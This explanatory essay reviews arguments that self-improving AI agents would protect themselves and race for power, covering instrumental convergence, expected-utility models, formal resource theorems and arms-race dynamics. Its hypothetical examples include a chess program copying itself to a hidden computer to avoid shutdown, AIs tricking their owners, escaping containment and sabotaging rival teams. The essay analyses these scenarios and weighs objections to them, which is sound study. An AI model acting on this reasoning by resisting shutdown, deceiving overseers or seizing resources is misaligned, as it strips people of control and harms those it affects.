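# Self-Protection and the Race for Power among Self-Improving AI Agents

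## The argument and its assumptions

An AI system that pursues a goal usually has some reason to keep running, because most goals go unmet once the system pursuing them stops. Since about 2007, some writers on AI safety have argued further that an AI with almost any goal, facing humans who can switch it off and rival AIs that may overtake it, would be rational to make itself more capable as fast as it can and to gather power. An economist and a law professor have since disputed one part of this argument, and a philosopher has disputed another.

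Suppose a company tells a chess program to play as many good games as it can against the public. It gives the program no other instructions, not even to protect itself. The program infers from company messages that the engineers may well switch it off next month, and that another firm is building a stronger AI that will compete for the same computers. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016) sums up the program's reason to protect itself: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess once you are off, then you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows this easily, but that adults in his audiences have stood up, red in the face, to shout objections. In a better-known version, published in Scientific American, a robot's goal of fetching coffee gives it a reason to disable its own off switch.

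### Terms

In this debate, an agent is a system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve some goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that it doesn't matter whether the system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The agent doesn't need an inner life either, since the argument only requires it to act as if it had fears and beliefs. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, uses such words about AI but notes that readers can take them all as metaphor.

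A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, as the program pursues chess. An instrumental goal, such as more memory or a reliable power supply, is something it pursues because it helps with the final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Omohundro had called these "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

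Self-preservation means acting to avoid shutdown, damage or a change of goals. For software, avoiding a change of goals may matter most. Bostrom points out that an agent that can copy itself exactly has little reason to care about any one machine. But if every copy of a chess-playing agent stops caring about chess, none of them will pursue it.

Self-improvement means an agent making itself more capable, whether by rewriting its own code, adding hardware or copies, or building a new system. The resulting system is its successor, and goal retention means that the successor pursues the same final goals as the agent that made it. Omohundro (2007) said in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* that software able to model and change every part of itself did not yet exist, but that he knew of at least five groups trying to build it. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude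 wrote more than 80 per cent of the code going into the company's codebases. In that case a company is using AI to improve its AI, with people still reviewing the work, which falls short of an agent improving itself for its own purposes.

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, even when others resist. It overlaps with capability but is not the same. A better library of openings makes the chess program more capable but gives it almost no power. An administrator's password for the data centre gives it much more power, and would do so even if the program's goal were proving theorems.

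### Expected utility

The argument takes its idea of rational choice from economics. Omohundro's Stanford talk describes the method, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The agent has a utility function, which gives every possible future a number according to how much the agent prefers it, and beliefs in the form of probabilities. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by that result's probability, then adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It takes the action with the highest expected utility.

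Suppose that the chess program counts one unit of utility per game and would play 10,000 more games if left alone. It estimates a 30 per cent chance of being shut down, and any shutdown would happen before the first of those games. Doing nothing therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10,000 = 7,000. The program could instead copy itself to a computer that the engineers do not know about. Copying uses processing time equivalent to 500 games but removes the danger entirely, so its expected utility is 10,000 − 500 = 9,500, and the program chooses to copy itself.

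The figures are invented, but varying them shows when copying is the better choice. Even a small chance of shutdown can be enough. If that chance is *p*, doing nothing is worth (1 − *p*) × 10,000, which is less than the 9,500 for copying once *p* exceeds 5 per cent. But copying may itself bring on a shutdown. If *q* is the chance that the engineers find the copy and, in alarm, delete everything, copying is worth (1 − *q*) × 9,500. With the original 30 per cent threat, copying is then better than doing nothing only if *q* is below about 26 per cent.

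The utility function in this example also counts only games, so deceiving the engineers does not lower the program's utility. Similarly, the chess robot in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) becomes a killer because its utility function puts no negative weight on murdering the man who keeps trying to unplug it.

### Where "paranoid" comes from

The word "paranoid" entered this debate on 9 September 2007, at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro lists four tendencies that he expected in almost any self-improving system: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He said one fear was that the first three would produce an AI that looks to humans like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He had just mentioned *The Corporation*, a documentary that applies psychiatric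 criteria to companies and finds that many of them behave as sociopaths. The phrase therefore described outward behaviour. Omohundro contrasted the first three tendencies with creativity, which he presented as more human. At a conference in Memphis six months later, he spoke of a sociopath obsessed with chess and left out the word "paranoid".

Paranoia here means acting to insure against unconfirmed threats. The term does not describe an AI's feelings, and unlike the clinical term, it does not imply that the beliefs behind the behaviour are false. A chess program that copies itself because it faces a 6 per cent chance of shutdown is paranoid in this sense, even though its arithmetic is correct.

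Omohundro expected such caution because he thought a self-improving AI would look ahead. Evolution, he argued, removes only the weaknesses that something is already exploiting. He recalled a bird that came back every day for a month to fight its reflection in a car bumper, a situation evolution had not prepared it for. A self-improving AI would consider "not just threats that currently exist but all possible vulnerabilities", as long as removing them did not take too many resources. By vulnerabilities he chiefly meant faults in the system's own decision-making that waste its resources, so applying the remark to enemies is a further step. Turchin and Denkenberger take that step in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, where their list of an AI's enemies ends with hypothetical ones, namely a rival AI that may appear later and alien AI in space.

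### The six assumptions

The full argument is scattered across these works, so the six-premise version below is a reconstruction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also used six premises to make the broader case that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad (2026) critically examines them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith's premises concern what people will build and what will then happen to humanity, whereas those below concern the position of a single agent.

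1. The agent has goals that reach into the future and that suffer if anyone stops or alters it.
2. It faces real or possible threats from humans, rival AIs or its own successors.
3. More capability and more resources reduce those threats more than they provoke new ones.
4. The agent can improve without losing its goals.
5. Waiting is costly, because rivals improve too.
6. No cheaper protection, such as obedience, agreement or law, will do.

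Therefore the agent should improve fast and gather power.

"Should" in the conclusion carries no moral approval. It means that this course scores highest by the agent's own utility function.

Assumption 1 depends mostly on the agent's goals extending into the future. A program whose only goal is to win its current game has little reason to keep running until next year. Bostrom therefore argues for self-preservation only in agents whose final goals extend some way ahead, though he does not require them to value survival for its own sake. Omohundro sets aside "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. But even a modest-looking goal can extend far into the future. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paper clips. After making them, it keeps gathering resources to check that it really has 32, as long as it has no better use for those resources.

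Turchin and Denkenberger give the fullest list of the threats in assumption 2: the AI's own creators (who can turn it off), nation states, other teams building AI, other AIs that already exist, and hypothetical enemies. They think stopping the other teams would probably be more urgent for the AI than disarming states, since a rival AI could be a much harder opponent. A later part of their chapter discusses how an AI might avoid war with its successors.

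Assumption 3 is a comparison, and the *q* in the chess calculation is a small example of it. Bostrom mentions that an agent could use spare resources to build backup systems and perimeter defences. These would plainly help against some dangers, but they may also frighten others into arming, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Bostrom wrote that when an AI cannot rule out other powerful AIs, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

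Assumption 4 takes for granted that an agent will keep its goals when it modifies itself, but Omohundro worried about this from the start. An agent that makes its algorithms more efficient benefits from then on, but if the same edit subtly changes its goals, it will behave badly from then on by its present standards. His example is a book-loving agent that becomes a book burner through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. He concluded that such systems would study themselves closely before changing anything, but he still expected them to modify themselves. The argument depends on that expectation being correct, or at least on the agent judging the risk to be small compared with the gain.

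Under assumption 5, an agent loses the most by waiting if the first agent to pull ahead can obtain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to stop all rivals from ever catching up. Bostrom describes this as a special case, in which the agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It would then place a very high value on improving its own mind. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that if a thousand teams were to succeed at random points within one year, about eight hours would separate the first AI from the second. They concede that most existing teams are working on something narrower. Even so, a team that hears that a competitor's AI has begun to improve itself may start its own before it is ready.

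Assumption 6 rules out the alternatives to power. The chess program could play well, answer the engineers honestly and rely on them to keep it. It could offer them something in return for a longer run. It could also seek legal protection, a possibility Omohundro raised in 2007 when he said that a system bent on preserving itself would want something like constitutional protection for property rights. However, Turchin and Denkenberger quote a formal analysis by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which rational agents trade and cooperate only while that benefits them more than taking resources by force. The argument holds only if every such protection is too weak or takes too many resources for the agent to rely on.

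### What the replies deny

Salib denies assumption 4, arguing that an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original much as a superhuman AI would threaten humans. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans had already found in a formal model that, under certain designs, an AI would hold back from developing power for this reason. Those who expect agents to bargain deny assumption 6, because an agreement that holds would protect each party more efficiently than a race. They also deny assumption 5, because an agent loses little by waiting when its rivals are waiting too. Thorstad denies assumption 1 in the strong form that the conclusion requires, in which the goals that power would serve outweigh everything else the agent values. He observes that he has plenty of uses for money but would still not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it.

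## Why a goal-seeking agent would protect itself by gaining power

Omohundro argued that an agent that wastes resources, by the standard of its own goals, has a reason to fix whatever causes the waste. He claimed that enough of these fixes would turn almost any system into an expected-utility maximizer, which would defend itself and collect resources whatever its goal was.

### From waste to expected utility

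In his Summit talk, Omohundro imagined someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person would keep driving around the bay, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere better by their own standards. Circular preferences like these are one of the vulnerabilities he had in mind.

Beliefs can be faulty in the same way. Suppose an agent gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60 per cent chance of winning. It will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the first horse wins, and another 60 pence for the same ticket on the second. It has spent £1.20 to collect £1, whichever horse wins. According to a theorem that Omohundro adapted from von Neumann and later economists, an agent free of all such vulnerabilities must act as if it maximizes expected utility. The earlier proofs assumed axioms that a rational agent ought to accept.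 Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey any particular axioms, so he started from losses like these, which give an agent of any design a reason to change.

The agent also has to look for its own faults. Omohundro told his Stanford audience that it would, because an improvement to itself makes every later action more effective. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) concluded that self-improving systems would converge on a single architecture, the rational agent of economics. He did not think programmers could easily prevent self-improvement. In Memphis, he considered locking a system out of its own machine code, or giving it a kind of nausea at the thought of changing that code. The system could get round either measure by building a second system to run the improved computations, or by running them in a new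 layer on top of the unchanged code.

No real system can maximize expected utility exactly. Finding the best action by brute force takes on the order of *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N* steps, where *S* is the number of possible observations, *A* the number of possible actions and *N* the number of moments at which the agent acts. If all three are ten, that is 10^21 steps. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) therefore looked at systems that do as well as their computing power allows. As that power grows, the best design changes from fixed responses to learning, then to deliberation and eventually to self-improvement. He expected a weak system to have the same motives as a strong one, and to build up its resources until it could act on them.

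Bostrom found the betting argument less convincing. He argued that an agent that expects no clever bookmakers, or that refuses bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that all self-improving systems end up perfectly rational. But the later steps only require an agent to plan well enough to notice that it can't achieve its goals while it is switched off.

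### The chess robot's defences

Omohundro's fullest account of self-protection is the 2013 text that his company, Self-Aware Systems, put online. It describes a chess robot that values winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot would resist being unplugged, since it can't win games while unplugged. Omohundro uses this example to answer roboticists who reassure nervous visitors that they can always unplug a machine.

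The same reasoning applies to damage and theft. The robot has reason to toughen its body, keep several copies of its data, and check them for errors. It also has reason to store those copies in different places, since a fire or flood usually strikes only one. It would want protection against hackers and ways to detect lies, because other agents could gain by breaking in or by deceiving it into giving up resources.

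An agent can also protect its goal by making copies of itself. If many robots are playing chess in many cities, losing one matters less. Omohundro still expected each copy to protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to chess than of the others'. That reason looks weaker for software that can inspect an exact duplicate line by line. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that, in general, an agent should prefer to continue only if continuing scores higher than stopping after it has counted all the downsides, and that continuing may not score higher if the task is complete or another system can take over.

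Above all, the robot would protect its utility function. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because a robot that also plays checkers plays less chess. Omohundro allowed exceptions, such as a very poor system that might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed and lose them all. In Memphis he credited Carl Shulman with another case, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge harms its own interests, and shows this to others as a deterrent. The agent protects its present goals because doing so usually serves them, but changes them when that serves them better.

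### From defence to resources and speed

Backups, guards and distant copies all take resources. Omohundro reduced resources to space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). The chess robot could also spend money on chess books and tutors, so it would have reason to acquire more resources both to protect itself and to play better chess.

Omohundro's remarks on conflict show how much power an agent might seek for safety alone. An agent with too little matter or energy can neither defend itself nor attack. An attacker with a large enough multiple of the defender's resources can overwhelm it by sending sufficient force against each small part. Omohundro thought that between these extremes, a weaker defender could hold out against a stronger attacker for a long time, but he did not know how large the multiple had to be. An agent that doesn't know this either, and cannot tell how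 strong its future enemies will be, has a reason to gather more resources than it may need. But if a defender can hold out against much stronger attackers, the agent can be fairly safe without being the strongest party.

An agent has reason to act quickly because it benefits for longer from whatever it gains early. If it acquires a computer today instead of in a year, it can use the computer for longer, and nobody else can take it in the meantime. Finding a better algorithm takes effort only once and benefits the agent for the rest of its life, so it does best to find such algorithms early. Eventually it has a reason to redesign itself entirely, which requires an accurate model of how it works, especially of its utility function.

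Omohundro's theory also limits how far an agent should go to protect itself. He noted that toughening and backups use up resources, so an agent has to balance them against efficiency. Under his resource balance principle, an agent moves resources between its parts until one more unit would add the same expected utility in each. The chess robot should therefore stop buying locks once the same money would win more games if spent on chess tutors. Spending everything on security would be irrational by the robot's own standards, because it would survive for centuries but play very little chess. How much it should spend depends on how dangerous its surroundings are and how well the locks work.

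### Bostrom's list

Bostrom named five instrumental goals that agents would converge on: self-preservation, keeping their final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. His list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's, but his claim differed in strength. Bostrom held that achieving these things would improve an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. More intelligent agents are more likely to do so because they are better at recognizing what would help.

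He also held that each item takes effort or resources to get, so an agent may not always want it. An agent with reliable experts to consult may not need to be clever itself. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. New technology takes effort to learn and to fit in with the old. An agent that can't easily gather raw materials or turn them into something useful may do better to leave them where they are.

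Bostrom argues that an agent might expand without limit mainly because advanced technology reduces the resources needed to expand. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, it can settle much of the observable universe by building one successful probe, provided nobody else lives there. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build computers that work out how best to run the planet, and to build ever-stronger defences around it. Each extra defence might add very little safety, but the agent would keep building as long as the benefit outweighed the resources used. This argument makes resource-gathering look almost inevitable for an agent with mature technology and no rivals, but we can infer much less from it about an agent that depends on rented computers and on people who can read its logs.

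Bostrom concluded that an agent calculating the decimals of pi would in many situations have a reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, which he noted in a footnote might include humans. Others dispute that an agent is likely to do something just because it would be useful. Thorstad thinks the usual defences of instrumental convergence establish too weak a form of it, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that something useful for one of an agent's goals may not be useful for all of its goals together.

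### A formal model of resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express these arguments mathematically. Their model universe has *n* regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its current state. The agent also has a pool of resources, including energy, matter, and technology, which it divides among the regions. More resources in a region may allow more actions there, and actions may consume or produce resources.

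When the agent halts, it adds up the utility of each region's final state:

*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ

The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest total utility. It is indifferent to a region if that region's utility is the same in every state. Suppose humans live in one such region, *h*.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that may use resources at first but eventually replaces them and yields some new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later produce at least that much. They prove that if a region *h* offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle, at least one optimal plan takes resources from *h*. This is a weak result, since another optimal plan may take nothing from *h*.

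Their second theorem is stronger. Let *u* be the highest total the agent can reach in all the other regions without resources from *h*. If the resources from *h* would allow a total above *u*, every optimal plan takes resources from *h*. Leaving *h* alone cannot be optimal because it gives the agent at most *u* plus the constant it assigns to *h*, while taking the resources gives it more than *u* plus the same constant. A third theorem covers an agent that cares about *h*. If the state of *h* can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the agent still takes the resources whenever they would raise the total elsewhere above *u* + Δ.

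The paper illustrates this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which regions are strings of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s. It can burn a bit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. In a small example with invented numbers, the agent's own region is 0000, the humans' region is 1010, and the agent gives no weight to the humans' region. If it leaves the humans alone, it must burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it can flip all four of its own and end with four 1s.

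An agent that cares about the humans' region may still change it. Suppose the agent values each 1 in that region twice as much as a 1 in its own. Its best plan is now to burn three of its own bits and use the energy to turn the humans' 1010 into 1111, with one flip left over for itself. Humans who liked 1010 lose it whether or not the agent cares about the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent will interfere with the region whatever its values are. That is slightly too strong, because an agent that gave the region enough weight would not have touched it if it had started as 1111. Their broader point still holds, since human preferences are complicated and an agent's are unlikely to match them by accident.

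The model is limited as an account of self-protection because its agent stands outside its universe, where nothing can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing death as a region entering a state after which the agent's actions have no effect, but they call devices like this "somewhat ad hoc". The agent's utility depends only on the final state, so it has no reason to hurry. It also finds the best plan without error, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the results may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm would find.

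The model's most important gap is that it leaves out human resistance. In the model, the agent's actions in one region affect other regions only through its resources. If humans responded to the theft of their energy by destroying the agent's computers elsewhere, the theft would no longer count as a "cheap lunch" and the theorems would not apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth would be worth stripping, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and living matter holds around a hundred million more. These figures measure what an agent could gain, without accounting for resistance. The paper's most alarming case, in which the agent rearranges the human region instead of trading with it, assumes that humans cannot prevent it.

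### When expansion makes an agent safer

For an agent that people could still stop, the danger of provoking them has to enter the calculation. Suppose the agent values its future at *V* and has a probability *p* of being stopped if it stays as it is. Expansion lowers that probability to *p′* but costs *c*, and adds a probability *q* of provoking a fatal response. For small probabilities, and counting only safety, it should expand if

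(*p* − *p′*)*V* > *c* + *qV*

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 10,000 games of chess, *p* is 5 per cent, *p′* is 1 per cent and *c* is 100 games, or 0.01*V*. Expansion then saves the program 400 games on average. If *q* is 2 per cent, the program loses 100 games by expanding and an expected 200 from retaliation, so it expands. If *q* is 4 per cent, the total expected loss is 500 games, so it does not expand. The decision changes when *q* is 3 per cent, and a program could easily misjudge a risk by more than that.

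Gaining power is therefore a good way for the program to protect itself only under some values of these quantities. A larger future does not always make expansion worthwhile, because *V* multiplies the expected loss from retaliation as well as the expected benefit of safety. If the program expected to play a million games and still lost 100 by expanding, that loss would hardly matter, but it would still refrain at a *q* of 4 per cent. The danger it already faces matters more. Expansion can reduce its chance of being stopped by at most *p*, so a program with a 1 per cent chance of being stopped should not accept a 2 per cent chance of retaliation, while one with a 50 per cent chance of being stopped might accept a much higher risk.

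The benefit also runs out. After the first expansion, the program has only a 1 per cent risk left to remove, worth 100 games. If a second expansion also used up 100 games, the program would gain nothing from it, even if it were certain to provoke nobody. An agent would keep adding defences endlessly, as Bostrom describes, only if each one used up less than the last or if the agent had a second motive to expand, as most agents in these arguments do. If the new computers also let the program play 200 more games, that gain would be added to the left-hand side, and the program would expand even at a *q* of 4 per cent.

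*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a related choice over time. At every step, an agent earns a reward and risks being shut down. It can remove that risk by confronting humans, but doing so brings a one-off loss, which includes possible damage from the conflict. How much reward the agent should be willing to give up for safety depends heavily on its patience. With a 5 per cent risk per step, an agent that values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the one before should be willing to give up more than 80 steps' worth. An agent that values each step's reward at half the one before should be willing to give up less than one step's worth.

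*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies the most interesting remaining calculation as the probability that an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Nobody knows how likely a real AI would be to succeed or how much it would lose by failing, and any assumption about what it would want and what it would have to risk is hard to justify.

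### Countering the drives by design

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". At the Summit he said that an agent whose top-level goals contradict a drive does not have to follow it, though holding back leaves the agent economically worse off. Designers could limit how many resources an agent should use, or include other people's interests in its utility function. In the chess program's calculation, a strong enough dislike of harming people would raise *c* until expansion was never worthwhile. The 2026 confrontation model represents an aligned agent in much the same way, with a penalty for confrontation far larger than any possible gain.

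This is probably consistent with his claim that an AI would get around a built-in nausea at changing its own code, because the nausea discourages only one method of self-improvement. The agent would still benefit from improving itself, so it has a reason to look for another method. If its goal gives low utility to the outcome itself, it has no reason to look for another way to reach it. Such a goal is hard to write, though, because the designers have to describe the outcome correctly.

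Omohundro also wanted mathematical proof that early systems would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and limit their self-improvement so that these constraints stayed in force. But a proof applies to a model of the machine, and a system with a reason to escape would look for places where the model is wrong. He cited researchers who had used one virtual machine to recover a secret key from another on the same computer, although the two were supposed to be separate. So the system should also have goals that favour obeying its constraints. It would still need the proofs, because an obedient system may misunderstand what its designers meant.

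He proposed using such limited systems to help design less limited ones, much as builders hold up a stone arch with a wooden frame until the last stone is in. Harmful systems without these constraints can be more aggressive and use their resources more efficiently, he wrote, so safe systems would need more resources than harmful ones to keep up.

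## Why rivals could turn self-protection into a race

Suppose the chess program adds computers to make itself safer. A rival AI that wants the same computers is now less safe, so it adds some too, and the program ends up no safer. The program can no longer treat its chance of being stopped as fixed, because that chance depends partly on what the rival expects the program to do. Two agents could race in this way even if they would be content to leave each other alone.

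### Fear and anticipation

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined a man who plants and builds where no government protects him. Others may join forces to take his land, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from the next invader. Hobbes concluded that there is "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation". By anticipation he meant mastering other people, by force or trickery, until nobody else is strong enough to endanger him. He thought this was no more than self-preservation required.

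During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling studied whether such fear can reinforce itself. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) tried to model how two rational players could become victims of their expectations of each other. Schelling (1980) gives the example of a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Attacking first for either reason is called preemption.

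Schelling gave each side a known chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps by mistake. If both sides calculate correctly, these chances do not multiply as each worries about the other's worries, although he had expected them to. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both still do best to wait. If that chance rises above 50 per cent for even one side, both attack at once. Fear builds up gradually only between people who act out of nervousness, each becoming more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened. An AI that maximizes expected utility should behave like the calculating player, so it could switch from complete restraint to attack after a small change in its estimate of how likely a rival is to attack.

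Even peaceful states alarm each other when one state's defences threaten the others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) calls this the security dilemma. A householder who puts bars on the windows threatens only burglars, but Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that also threatened every other country with a coast or overseas trade. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state may arm against what a friendly neighbour could become. The same worry applies with more force to a rival AI that can rewrite itself.

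### Military AI

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI would have a reason to arm itself if it aimed to exist for a long time or had goals that covered the whole Earth. They call this militarization and define it broadly to include any means of killing an opponent or changing its will without negotiating, so a virus or a fake news campaign would count as much as a missile.

The AI's methods would depend on the enemy. It might trick its owners or look for flaws in the software that contains it. It would also have reason to stop them from starting a second copy of it with different goals. It could erase other teams' hard drives, insert errors into their code, or disturb their researchers with late-night telephone calls. States would be harder to deal with if they had advanced AI, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect the conflict to be more violent when the gap in power is smaller.

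They conclude that military AI is almost inevitable partly by setting aside the AIs that would not fit that conclusion. An AI that does not seek to dominate, they write, will probably have little effect on the world, and one that refuses to fight will lose to one that does. This argument is about which AIs would end up in control. It gives an individual AI a reason to arm only if that AI expects to be in a contest for control and has some chance of winning.

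Their chapter also gives a reason for an AI not to revolt early. An AI that turns on its owners has to escape and improve itself at the same time, and these tasks conflict because escaping calls for a small, agile program that watches the outside world, while self-improvement calls for a larger one that can examine itself at length. An AI whose owners help it avoids this conflict, so it should pull ahead. Turchin and Denkenberger infer that the winner would probably come from a military project and might turn on its owners only after taking over the world. Competition between AIs may therefore give each a reason to stay on good terms with humans for a while.

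### Eight hours

The time an agent has to decide depends on how closely its rivals follow. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate a gap of eight hours between the first AI and the second, assuming that 1,000 teams succeed at random moments within one year. They call this figure the median, but it is closer to the mean. A year has 8,760 hours, and 1,000 random moments divide it into 1,001 gaps with an average length of about 8.8 hours. Short gaps are more common than long ones, so the median is lower, at about 6 hours. The chance that the second AI appears more than a day after the first is about 6 per cent.

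The assumptions affect the gap far more than this slip does. With ten teams instead of 1,000, the average gap is 33 days, or about eleven months if their success dates are spread over ten years. The gap also grows if success dates cluster around a typical date, because the earliest teams are then outliers. For 1,000 teams whose dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months, the expected gap between the first two is nearly four weeks.

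In the past, rivals have sometimes reached the same goal almost together and sometimes years apart. Turchin and Denkenberger mention Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed their telephone patents within hours of each other. Shulman and Armstrong, in an outline of a paper on AI arms races between states, list the first tests by the first five nuclear powers, which took place in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Nobody knows which pattern self-improving AI would follow.

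### Why haste favours risk

An AI that fears a close rival has less time to check its own improvements. Suppose it has designed a successor that has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning its goals, that a week of testing would remove this danger, and that being overtaken would be just as bad as the successor abandoning those goals. With ten teams spread over one year, the chance of a rival appearing during that week is about 18 per cent, so the AI should skip the test. If the teams are spread over ten years, the chance is about 2 per cent, and the AI should run it.

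Turchin and Denkenberger make the same point without numbers. They argue that the first AI must either grow very quickly by riskier methods, which may introduce bugs or stop it from working, or accept that it will have opponents. Small changes that leave its core alone would give it less of an advantage. They therefore expect a military AI to work on improved copies of itself, so it must be able to switch off a faulty copy that is cleverer than it is.

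Haste would also affect how an AI fights. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI with little time to prefer simple and brutal plans, because they take less computation to devise. If the AI then broke down, its weapons might keep operating without it. Shulman and Armstrong describe a similar pressure on governments. Giving AI systems more computing power speeds up research but makes it impossible for people to supervise them closely, and the least cautious governments are most likely to take the lead.

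### Why well-meaning AIs might arm

Two AIs that both want to help humanity may still arm against each other if either doubts the other's goals. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that if their goals were identical, one could turn itself off, and if their goals were close enough, the two could merge. But each would have to know the other's goals. An AI might lie about them, and even source code it showed as proof could be fake. The two may therefore keep a truce while building weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Weapons would also strengthen an AI's bargaining position, so it might build them without planning to use them.

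Such a standoff could be especially bad for the people both AIs want to help. If each AI knows that the other values human lives, it can threaten those lives to get its way. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that the AIs could use human suffering as a kind of currency.

Jervis gives a reason to think this danger is limited. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed, because they expected to be on the same side. An AI confident that another shares its goals should likewise welcome the other's growth. The case for arming therefore depends on how much the two doubt each other, and on whether small differences in their goals would matter once one controlled everything.

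### Lem's two brains

Turchin and Denkenberger trace the idea of an AI arms race to *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. A character in the novel imagines that the nuclear arms race has reached its limit and that only the command staff's brain is left to improve. Human brains cannot be improved, so both sides build strategic computers. The character compares these computers to chess machines, saying that a machine that looks ten moves ahead always beats one that looks eight or nine ahead.

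The computers then need more data and more control over society. For example, a computer may want more of a certain kind of steel and ask for a loan to pay for it. If parliament stops to debate the loan, the other side may take the lead, so parliament loses its say. There are now two growing brains on opposite sides of the ocean, and the first thing each demands is "to increase it—the brain itself!" The character concludes that their contest would be even more destructive than nuclear war, and that nuclear war would therefore be better.

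Humans build both machines in this story for defence, and neither machine hates anyone or has an unusual goal. But the story assumes that the machine that looks slightly further ahead always wins. If a machine that looks eight moves ahead could usually hold one that looks ten moves ahead to a draw, parliament would have time for its debate.

### Rivals that do not exist yet

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that even an AI with no rivals might never disarm, because aliens could always exist at some unknown distance, and the better-prepared side would win. They hope the AI would be rational enough to weigh such preparations against doing good, as Omohundro's resource balance principle requires.

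For a superintelligence, another AI on Earth is a much more likely danger than aliens, because people who have built one superintelligence can probably build a second. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would therefore want to stop humans from creating competitors, including any that its own developer might build. A competitor might destroy it or force it to share resources it could otherwise keep. They describe stopping competitors as an urgent goal "with a deadline that the ASI [artificial superintelligence] doesn't control", which might push a young AI to act before it is ready.

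An agent that only fears destruction could relax if it were sure that its rivals would leave it alone, but an agent that wants every available resource would gain by stopping even a harmless rival. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI with at least some open-ended goals, which it could always advance further with more resources. They add that a group of AIs that had agreed to divide the universe among themselves would not want to admit newcomers either.

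Unseen agents can also be a reason for restraint. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers an agent that wants only to survive and has found another agent within reach. It can strike, collaborate or do neither, without knowing who else is there. In one example, it knows that the other agent will keep attacking it. If no hidden agent acts, striking first gives it 2.63 expected steps of survival over three steps, and doing nothing gives it 1.91. But whether or not it strikes, a hidden agent might destroy the other agent, and then attack it if it had struck or help it if it had not.

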